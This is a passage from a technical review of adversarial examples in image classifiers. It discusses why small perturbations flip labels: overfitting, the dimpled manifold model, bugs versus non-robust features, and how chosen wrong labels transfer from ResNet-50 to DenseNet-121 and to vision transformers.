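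Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white, depending on the class, then replaced 5 per cent of the images with pure noise. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between two classes, was within 3 degrees of the ideal direction when it was allowed to misclassify some training images. When it had to classify every training image correctly, it tilted by 87 degrees, and faint noise-like perturbations were enough to make it misclassify images. With handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt.

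Some tilt therefore improves accuracy on new images, which makes it hard to separate this view from the previous ones. A direction in which images vary little but which still helps predict the class resembles what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful non-robust feature. Only the tilt beyond what improves accuracy, which fits accidents of the training set, is a flaw in the sense of this section. Tanay and Griffin suspect that this excess tilt is mainly what affects deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes it.

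Nakkiran produced a similar flaw in a ResNet-18 by training it on 10,000 images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

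No faint pattern in these images predicts the class, so the weakness can only come from fitting the noisy labels. ImageNet's labels are much cleaner, but a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, labelled as only one of the two, might have a similar, milder effect.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training normally places the decision boundary close to the images, and that this closeness is not a sign of overfitting. Their model assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

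In a three-dimensional analogy, all photographs lie on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, some of cats and some of guacamole. According to the model, the boundary between the two classes is a second sheet that almost coincides with the first, rather than a vertical wall between the two groups. It dips slightly below the cats and rises slightly above the guacamole, and everything above it counts as "cat". A cat picture is therefore far from any picture of guacamole but only slightly above the boundary.

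Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the boundary starts in a random position. Each misclassified image pushes it past that image, while images already on the correct side have little effect. Most of the pushes therefore move the boundary towards the sheet, and it soon clings there. In the second phase, training forms shallow dimples around the images. The dimples can be very shallow if the network's scores change steeply in the vertical direction, and gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones. Small simulated networks went through both phases. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary was already small at the start, fell during the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated.

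A network with a thousand classes has a separate boundary for each pair, and pixel space has enough dimensions for each boundary to stay close to the sheet of natural images in its own direction. The model thus explains how small perturbations can change the label of the same beagle picture to either "viaduct" or "toaster". It also explains why the perturbation for "guacamole" doesn't look green or mushy, since it is at right angles to the direction in which guacamole pictures lie. The model less easily explains why untargeted attacks favour the class the network ranked second, unless the dimples in the boundary are shallower between classes that the network tends to confuse.

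### Objections to the dimpled model

If the model is right, adversarial perturbations should point away from the image surface more than random ones do. Shamir and colleagues tested this by approximating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its part along the surface. They also ran attacks restricted to the surface.

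| Data set | Length ratio, attack | Length ratio, random vector | Share of the attack's effect due to the on-surface part (%) | Distance needed on the surface, compared with an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.68 | 7 | 8 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2 | 5.7 times |

The last two columns mostly repeat the first, so they add little support, even though an attack confined to the surface has to go much further. If the network is nearly linear around the image and the attack follows the gradient, a length ratio of $R$ implies that the on-surface part contributes $1/R^2$ of the effect and that an on-surface attack needs $R$ times the distance. For ImageNet, that predicts 3 per cent and 5.5 times, close to the measured values. The ImageNet ratio is lower than a random vector would give, so these perturbations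 did not point off the surface more than chance would predict. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations did so, by a small margin.

The ImageNet surface was also a rough approximation. Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only two classes, goldfish and white sharks, and gave it 3,584 dimensions. On average, test images were an ℓ2 distance of 38.8 from their reconstructions, while a perturbation of about 0.15 changed the label. The test may therefore be too crude to be evidence for or against the model.

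Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) object more directly in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured how far an image is from the decision boundary when the perturbation is limited to certain spatial frequencies. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the distance was small at low frequencies (coarse patterns) and large at high ones (fine detail). When they swapped the low and high frequencies in all the training images and trained again, the distances roughly swapped too. The boundary evidently depends on the information in the images, not just on the architecture.

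Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from every CIFAR-10 training image and trained a DenseNet-121 on the results. The new images did not vary in three quarters of the directions in pixel space. In those directions, the network's decision boundary was much further from the images than that of a network trained on the originals, although the dimpled model implies that the network was free to put it close. They conclude that networks build boundaries only along features that help to tell the classes apart.

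The model could still be defended, because the boundary needs to be close in only some of the directions off the surface, and many such directions remain among the low frequencies. But this defence gives up much of the original idea, that networks make use of the whole space around the images. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that other researchers have also found adversarial examples that stay on the surface. Those researchers regard them as ordinary errors of generalisation.

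The model has some theoretical support in a simple case. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that if all training images lie in a flat subspace, a two-layer network keeps a large gradient at right angles to it, and a small step in that direction can change the label. This happens because each training update adds only multiples of training images to the first layer's weights, so the part of the weights at right angles to all the images keeps its random starting values. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the effect. In 2024, Haldar, Xing and Song proved, also for two-layer networks, that the dimensions missing from the training data make the network more vulnerable without changing its accuracy on ordinary data. Neither result covers a deep convolutional network such as ResNet-50.

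Leftover random weights would be a flaw of a single network, since another network starts with different ones. They therefore don't easily explain why an adversarial example often fools a second network as well. Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model and hope that the shared shape of the image surface will help solve it.

They do have an answer to the relabelling experiment, in which a network trained only on perturbed, wrongly labelled images still classified ordinary ones. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance $d$ below the cats and $d$ above the guacamole. The attack moves cats down by $2d$ and guacamole up by $2d$. The second network has to label the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamole "cat". If its boundary stays close to these shifted images but bends back toward the original images by $d$, it ends up where the first network's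 boundary was, so it labels an ordinary cat "cat".

On this account, which is similar to Wallace's distillation argument, the perturbations pass the first network's boundary on to the second network and need not contain patterns from photographs. The account assumes that the second network bends its boundary by the right amount, which Shamir and colleagues don't test on real images. They present their model as complementary to the feature view, with directions off the surface serving as non-robust features.

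### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran approached the question from the other side and constructed adversarial examples that behave like bugs. He trained one ResNet-18, $f$, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, from different starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target $t$, his attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

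The first term makes the attacked network give the target label, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. He then tested whether the perturbed images also fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack. In a second test, he trained a new network on the perturbed images, relabelled so that every class took the label of the next. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 for the ℓ2 norm.

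| Attack | Target label on the attacked network (%) | Target label on a new network (%) | After relabelling: correct label on ordinary images (%) | After relabelling: shifted label on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

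His examples fooled the attacked network nearly every time but almost never fooled other networks. A network trained on them learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, and learned nothing that helped it classify ordinary images. So an attack can succeed without using predictive patterns, even when the perturbation stays within the usual size limit.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the result but reply that they never claimed adversarial examples couldn't be bugs, only that removing the bugs would leave networks vulnerable through their non-robust features. They also see the experiment as evidence that transfer and features are linked, since preventing transfer also prevented a new network from learning anything useful. They point out that the network trained on black and white images became vulnerable only when it overfitted noisy labels, so the data still played a part.

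Both sides can be right, because they describe different examples. Nakkiran writes that standard PGD finds features and that bugs are also abundant. His examples may not be pure bugs, however, because the second term of his loss rewards evidence for the correct class. A perturbation might therefore contain patterns of the target class along with patterns of the correct class that outweigh them in every network except the one under attack, which would also prevent transfer. Either way, he designed his attack to find examples that don't transfer, and the table doesn't show how often an ordinary attack finds one.

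### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure whether perturbations exploit flaws of a single network. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same architecture and training method but different starting weights, and averaged the four networks' probabilities. They reasoned that all five networks would learn the predictive patterns in the data, so a perturbation that alters those patterns should also change the average, while one that exploits a bug in the attacked network should barely change it.

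To compare the averaged probabilities $\tilde f$ before and after the attack, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and largest for sets that have no class in common. Dividing by its typical value $\rho$ for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the target class, gives the score

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adversarial}})\big)}{\rho}$$

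A score near 1 means that the other four networks respond to the attacked dog almost as if it were a cat, and a score near 0 means that their outputs hardly change. The scores have no natural cut-off, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range, so they report how many successful examples fall below each of three thresholds. The results are for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, under a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps.

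| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 66.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.10 (%) | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.05 (%) | 51.4 | 32.3 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.01 (%) | 23.1 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Most successful examples look like bugs by the loosest threshold at the smallest budget, but almost none do at 8/255. The trend is the same for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers, where the share below 0.10 falls from 34.7 per cent at 3/255 to 1.2 per cent at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than predictive patterns do, and that gradient attacks tend to use the patterns once the budget is large enough.

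The percentages cover only successful examples, and the attack succeeds far more often at 3/255 than at 1/255. As a share of all test images, bugs therefore rise from roughly 18 to 36 per cent before they disappear at larger budgets. The network may still have these bugs even when they no longer appear in the results. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, so an attack with a large budget may cross the boundary through a bug and then add predictive patterns before it produces the final image.

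The score is also less reliable at small budgets. An image that changes label at 1/255 was probably already close to the attacked network's boundary. Slightly altering a predictive pattern might be enough to change this network's label while hardly changing the probabilities of the other four, which have larger margins. The example would then count as a bug even though the perturbation altered a predictive pattern. The opposite error is also possible because all five networks share an architecture. If they develop the same overlaps between features, as some of the toy networks in the previous section did, an attack on those overlaps would transfer and count as an alteration of the data's patterns.

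Two further experiments suggest that the score nevertheless reflects a real difference. In one, Crawford and colleagues applied the ordinary image changes used in training (flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and slight colour shifts) to adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Standard PGD examples kept the target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Examples designed not to transfer, using Nakkiran's method, kept it 3.9 per cent of the time and returned to the original label 85.7 per cent of the time. The method may exaggerate the contrast, since it rewards evidence for the original class. Still, a network that has learned to ignore small crops and flips should recognise any pattern it learned from the data despite them, so the examples designed not to transfer evidently depend on something else.

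The other experiment trained the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the highest loss found within a small distance of the current weights and so avoids solutions where a slight change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss around bugs had a sharp minimum, while around other adversarial examples it was about as smooth as around ordinary images. With this training, the share of scores below 0.10 at 1/255 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent.

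The perturbation needed to alter predictive patterns averaged 0.013 per colour value, or about 3/255, with or without the new method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. The method removed many bugs but left the predictive patterns as fragile as before, which is the best evidence so far that the two weaknesses are separate.

### Bugs and unrelated labels

If ImageNet networks have the same mixture, they may mislabel two attacked pictures for different reasons, even if the labels are equally absurd. *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (Tanay, 2018) shows a picture of a dog that Inception v3 labels as a tabby cat or a trombone after slight changes. If the change to "trombone" altered predictive patterns, other networks should also give "trombone" a higher probability, and Inception v3 should usually keep the label after a small crop. If the change exploited a bug, neither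 should happen, and looking for a resemblance between the dog and a trombone would be pointless.

A slight flaw in a network can be enough to move the second-ranked class into first place, so flaws don't have to lead to low-ranked classes. They may be more useful for explaining wrong labels from far down the ranking, because an accident of training could bring one improbable class unusually close to one image.

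Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this mixture on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results, which might suggest that bugs are rare at the usual budget of 8/255, may not carry over, because an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values and often changes label after a much smaller perturbation. DeepFool, which stops soon after it crosses the boundary, could find more bugs than a long PGD attack. CIFAR-10's ten classes are also too few to show whether bugs produce more semantically distant labels than predictive patterns do. To find out, someone would have to train several ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different starting weights, score one network's adversarial examples with the others, and compare the scores with the semantic distance between the old and new labels.

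## Whether the wrong label carries over between ResNet and DenseNet

If an attack exploits a quirk of one network, it should not affect a second network. Transfer therefore tests all four explanations, but only if we record which wrong label the second network gives, not just whether it errs. The source is the network the attacker uses to compute the perturbation, and the receiver is the network that classifies the perturbed image.

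If perturbations exploit flaws specific to one network, the receiving network should usually keep the correct label and give the target label only by chance, about once in a thousand. If perturbations add patterns that go with the target class in photographs, a receiving network trained on the same photographs should often give the target label. The superposition view allows either result, since the toy networks shared nearly all attacks or very few, depending on how similarly they had arranged their features. On the geometric view, the receiving network also has a boundary close by, but the same perturbation crosses both boundaries only if the two networks are sensitive in overlapping directions. High dimension alone gives no reason to expect this overlap.

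If the second network is wrong but doesn't predict the target label, its error is weaker evidence that anything about the target carried over from the first network. An attack that only removes the evidence for "beagle" can make both networks wrong, with each predicting whatever class it had ranked next.

### Errors carried over, labels did not

In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested whether wrong labels carry over between ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs and five networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Each of the other networks misclassified 77 to 82 per cent of the untargeted examples made on ResNet-50. They gave the target label to only 1 to 4 per cent of the targeted examples made on ResNet-50, and no other pair of networks exceeded 4 per cent. When a target label anywhere in the top five predictions counted as a success, the highest rate was still only 10 per cent, and larger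 perturbations did not improve the results.

The label did carry over once they attacked four networks together and tested the fifth. The attack minimised

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, p_t^{(i)}(x') + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the target, the weights $\alpha_i$ are equal, and $d$ is the size of the change. ResNet-50, when left out of the attack, gave the target label for 46 per cent of the photographs. The rate was 24 per cent for VGG-16 and 11 per cent for GoogLeNet. The perturbations were larger than before, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 out of 255 instead of 23, but size alone had made no difference with a single source. A perturbation that works on four networks can't depend on a flaw of just one, so more of it is likely to work on a fifth. ResNet-50 also had an advantage, because two of the four sources were ResNets.

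Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. Yet in a plane through their photograph of an anemone fish, the networks had nearly the same boundaries around the correct label. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label on all three ResNets was "orange", although farther out the labels differed even among the ResNets. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its region for the correct label, which looks like a flaw specific to that network. The other networks lacked the hole, so an adversarial example in it would fool only VGG-16. These observations about boundaries and labels come from one plane through one photograph.

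### One step or many

Early results suggested that weaker attacks transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four Inception networks at a budget of 16/255, counting only images that had fooled the source. Of these, 47 to 59 per cent of one-step FGSM images also fooled the receiver, compared with 30 to 46 per cent for iterative FGSM and 9 to 15 per cent for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Two of the networks were Inception v3 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images, but transfer between them was hardly better than between the other pairs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the source's particular weights, much as a network can overfit to its training images.

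Part of the gap comes from the counting method. The transfer rates cover only images that fooled the source network, and FGSM fools its source on fewer images, perhaps the easier ones. In a second count, over all 1,000 images, the two Inception v3 networks misclassified 52 per cent of each other's FGSM images and 50 to 51 per cent of each other's iterative ones, so FGSM's advantage between those two networks almost disappears. These error rates include images that the receiving network would have misclassified without an attack.

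Later results differ on whether FGSM or a plain iterative attack transfers better. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, attacked ResNet-152 and tested the images on DenseNet-201. FGSM fooled the DenseNet on 37.5 per cent of them and PGD, the iterative attack, on 51.5 per cent. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found the reverse from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, with 54.6 per cent for FGSM and 36.5 per cent for iterative FGSM. The momentum attack, which is also iterative, beat both in each study, reaching 75.8 per cent in the first and 57.9 per cent in the second. Taking many steps therefore doesn't in itself prevent transfer. Momentum may favour directions that depend less on the details of one network.

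### Gradients through the skip connections

Wu and colleagues looked for the transferable part of the gradient inside the network. Write $J_i$ for the derivative of the function that ResNet block $i$ adds to its input. The derivative of two successive blocks is then

$$(1 + J_2)(1 + J_1) = 1 + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

The four terms correspond to four routes back through the network. The 1 is the route that uses only skip connections, each middle term is a route through the layers of one block, and the last term is the route through the layers of both. Wu and colleagues multiply every $J_i$ by a factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.2, a route through one block keeps a fifth of its weight and the route through both keeps a twenty-fifth, while the route along the skip connections keeps all of its weight. The rest of the attack is unchanged, and the method needs no extra computation. On DenseNets, they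 do the same with γ = 0.5.

They tested it on 5,000 validation photographs with ten-step untargeted attacks and a budget of 16/255.

| Source and receiver | PGD (%) | PGD with reduced block gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 to DenseNet-201 | 51.5 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152 | 59.8 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to Inception v3 | 30.7 | 57.4 |

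Adversarial examples from either family transfer better to the other than to Inception v3. Wu and colleagues think that the skip connections expose low-level information, such as edges and textures, that different networks share. The improvement is large, but the explanation is indirect, because changing γ doesn't show what the favoured gradient represents. On DenseNets, transfer fell again when γ became too small, which they attribute to lost information about the class. Their success rates count any wrong label, so a perturbation that damaged low-level features without adding evidence for any particular class would score just as well.

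### A chosen label from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that earlier attempts to transfer a chosen label from a single source network had mostly stopped too early. For several years, researchers had taken Liu and colleagues' result to mean that a chosen label hardly transfers this way. The new attack ran for up to 300 steps, while earlier studies had typically used no more than 20. It combined momentum, a slight smoothing of the gradient, and random resizing and padding of the image before each gradient calculation.

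They also replaced cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the source's probability for the target approaches 1, with a logit loss, $-z_t$, where $z_t$ is the target's logit. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_t$ is always −1. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that the receiver classified as the target label, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Source and receiver | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
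|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 13.2 |

A rate of 72.5 per cent is more than 700 times what chance would give, so flaws specific to one network can't be the general explanation for what these perturbations do. However, DenseNet-121 responds to most of what an attack on ResNet-50 adds, while ResNet-50 responds to much less of what an attack on DenseNet-121 adds. If the two networks had learned the same patterns and weighted them alike, the rates would be similar in both directions.

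The shrinking gradient explains only part of the logit loss's advantage, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The gradient's direction also differs. Cross-entropy pushes the target away from the classes that score closest to it on the source, and different classes may score closest on the receiver. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over other classes rose quickly in the first few iterations, while under the logit loss it kept growing. A larger lead on the source makes the target more likely to stay ahead on the receiver if only part of the perturbation's effect transfers.

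Of the three additions, random resizing mattered most. It gave substantial targeted transfer on its own, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Resizing forces the attack to find a pattern that still works when the image shifts or changes scale. Crawford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that examples designed not to transfer usually lost their wrong label after small crops and flips, so resizing may work partly by filtering out perturbations that don't transfer.

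Zhao and colleagues also varied how high the target had ranked on the unaltered image.

| Rank of the target before the attack | 2 | 10 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, target label on the receiver (%) | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Logit loss, target label on the receiver (%) | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |

The runner-up class is a weak test of whether the networks share patterns, because the receiving network may already rank that class highly and need only a small change to predict it. The last-ranked class doesn't have this advantage, yet it still carried over more than half the time with the logit loss. An unrelated label, such as "toaster" for a beagle, is therefore not necessarily specific to one network.

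In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and set no limit on the perturbation. The resulting images partly resembled the target class, and DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 84.1 per cent of those made on ResNet-50. They infer that a chosen label transfers through robust features that people also recognise, whereas non-robust features are enough to transfer an error. This inference goes beyond what the experiment shows, because an attacker with no limit can draw visible features that a limit of 16/255 would rule out.

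### Slightly robust sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used the same kind of attack, with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255, but their source models were versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with small ℓ2 budgets. The most useful training budget was 0.1, about half the average distance to the runner-up's boundary that Weng and colleagues measured on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that received the target label, using the logit loss.

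| ResNet-50 used as the source | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 0.1 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 usually carried their wrong label over to DenseNet-121 but almost never to ViT, a vision transformer. Using a very slightly robust ResNet-50 instead raised the rate on ViT more than eightfold but added only six percentage points on DenseNet-121. This suggests that DenseNet-121 shared many of the ordinary ResNet-50's fragile features and ViT did not.

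Making the source network robust beyond the best level reduced transfer to the convolutional networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust source doesn't use non-robust features that ordinary target networks rely on, so an attack on it doesn't change those features. If so, the wrong label carries over partly through non-robust features that the networks share, as well as through the features people recognise, which Zhao and colleagues had inferred were involved.

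The rates also depend on the particular trained network. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and essentially the same attack, Inception v3 gave the target label for 9.4 per cent of images in Zhao and colleagues' test and 43.6 per cent in this one. The two studies used different images, and probably different trained copies of the networks.

Springer and colleagues then asked whether many features carry over or only a few. They took a picture $x$ and changed an unrelated picture, within the same budget, until the source's second-to-last layer responded almost identically to both. If the receiver uses the same features, its second-to-last layer should also respond similarly to the two pictures. They measured this with the cosine similarity between the receiver's two responses, averaged over 9,900 pairs.

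| Receiver | Ordinary source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |

They conclude that ordinary networks share few features, with DenseNet-121 a partial exception, and that a label may transfer through a few highly vulnerable features. Changes along each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because some networks respond more similarly than others to any two pictures. DenseNet-121 still scores 0.584 with the most robust source, so part of its high value is probably unrelated to the attack.

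### Newer attacks and vision transformers

The broadest recent comparison is a February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. It uses ResNet-50 as the source model and 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and runs targeted attacks for 300 steps. The table shows how often each of four attacks produced the target label.

| Targeted attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
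|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 |
| Everywhere attack | 99.8 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 |

The best attack gets the target label from Swin, another vision transformer, as often as from VGG-16, a convolutional network. The low rates in 2021 therefore showed only that the attacks of the time used little of the evidence that transformers and convolutional networks share. The best attack still succeeds less often on ViT.

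The logit attack does much worse here than in the earlier studies, and it often fails even on the source model. Wang and colleagues recommend newer, more robust ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. These weights may account for part of the drop, so the figures can't be read as a trend over time. The benchmark doesn't test transfer to any DenseNet, so the 2020 and 2021 figures remain the more direct evidence for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

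The successful attacks all make the source harder to exploit in ways peculiar to itself. L2T transforms the image before each gradient calculation. The Everywhere attack works on many small regions of the image at once. Clean feature mixup blends features from other, unaltered images into the source's inner layers, so the perturbation has to survive the interference. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, go a step further and let the interference learn:

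$$\min_{x'} \max_{\Delta z} L\big(f(x'; \Delta z),\, t\big)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is a disturbance of the source network's inner features that makes the target label less likely, and the attacker looks for an image that the network still gives that label. An image that gets the target label only through one precise combination of features should fail under this disturbance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on the middle layers consistently transfer better than attacks on the final logits, because the middle layers contain more information that networks share. Their results for clean feature mixup support this, but feature space fine-tuning, which also attacks a middle layer, reached only 11.5 per cent on VGG-16, half the rate of the logit loss.

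Untargeted attacks have also improved. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for the change in the internal code of a generative model instead of in the pixels. Its examples from ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for a gradient attack called GI-FGSM. Sparse attacks, which change only some of the pixels, have transferred less well. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), conventional sparse attacks fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but other convolutional networks at most 20.3 per cent of the time on average. One sparse method designed for transfer reached 35.8 per cent on DenseNet-161. An attack that can change only a few pixels seems to depend more on the peculiarities of its source network.

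### How much of the evidence two networks share

The transfer attack may change every value by up to 16/255, which allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 24. That is about 38 times the average length of 0.647 that Weng and colleagues needed to reach a random class on ResNet-50. Because the attack is allowed such large perturbations, a transfer rate of 72.5 per cent doesn't mean that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 share 72.5 per cent of the evidence for the target label.

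If DenseNet-121's boundaries are about as close and its logits change linearly, the perturbation would need only about 3 per cent of its length along DenseNet-121's own shortest path to the target. A random perturbation has about 0.3 per cent of its length along any given direction, so the required overlap is ten times what chance provides but still small. This is also why Liu and colleagues could find gradients almost at right angles between networks that shared most errors. Networks are not linear over such distances, so the 3 per cent is only a rough guide, but it shows how a perturbation could be mostly specific to its source network and still produce the same wrong label in another.

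The effect of the perturbation budget supports this reading. In a test with ten target classes, Zhao and colleagues' attack carried the target label from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 for 75.9 per cent of images at 16/255 and 44.5 per cent at 8/255. Weng and colleagues made ResNet-50 itself output even its least likely class with an average perturbation of 3.8/255. Getting the same wrong label from a second network takes several times the perturbation and hundreds of steps. A short attack probably stops while much of the evidence it has added for the target label still affects only the source network.

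So the evidence for a target label seems to have a part that both networks share, which strong attacks can isolate, and a larger part specific to the source network. Flaws specific to the source network may explain many weak attacks, but not the labels that transfer to DenseNet-121 most of the time. The shared part is consistent with the view that networks learn the same faint patterns from ImageNet. It is also consistent with overlapping features, if ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 arrange them similarly, and transfer rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Any explanation requires decision boundaries close to the image, but their closeness doesn't explain why the two networks agree on "toaster".

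Nearly all of this concerns labels that an attacker chose. Recent work on untargeted attacks usually records only whether the receiver was wrong. *Season* (2026), for example, tests examples made on ResNet-50 against eight receivers, including DenseNet-121, and defines success as fooling the receiver. Reanalyzing the same outputs would be enough to measure how often both networks give the same wrong label, and whether they agree less often when that label is unrelated to the picture.

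## What adversarially trained networks and human viewers show

After a strong attack, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 often both label a photograph of a beagle as a toaster, while a person still sees only the beagle. The networks may use features that people don't. Adversarial training can test this, because it keeps the architecture and the photographs the same but makes the network stop relying on its most fragile features. If those features cause the unrelated labels, attacks on the retrained network should produce such labels less easily, and when they do, a person should be able to see why. Researchers have also studied the question by showing perturbed pictures to people.

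### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of photographs, the training program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their correct labels. The next attack targets the adjusted network, so memorising one set of perturbations doesn't help. With three attack steps per batch, training takes about four times as much computation as usual.

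A linear classifier shows what this does to weak patterns. Suppose colour value $i$ is on average $a_i$ above its midpoint in one class and $a_i$ below it in the other. If every weight has the right sign, the average score in favour of the correct class, after the worst attack, is

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\big(|a_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

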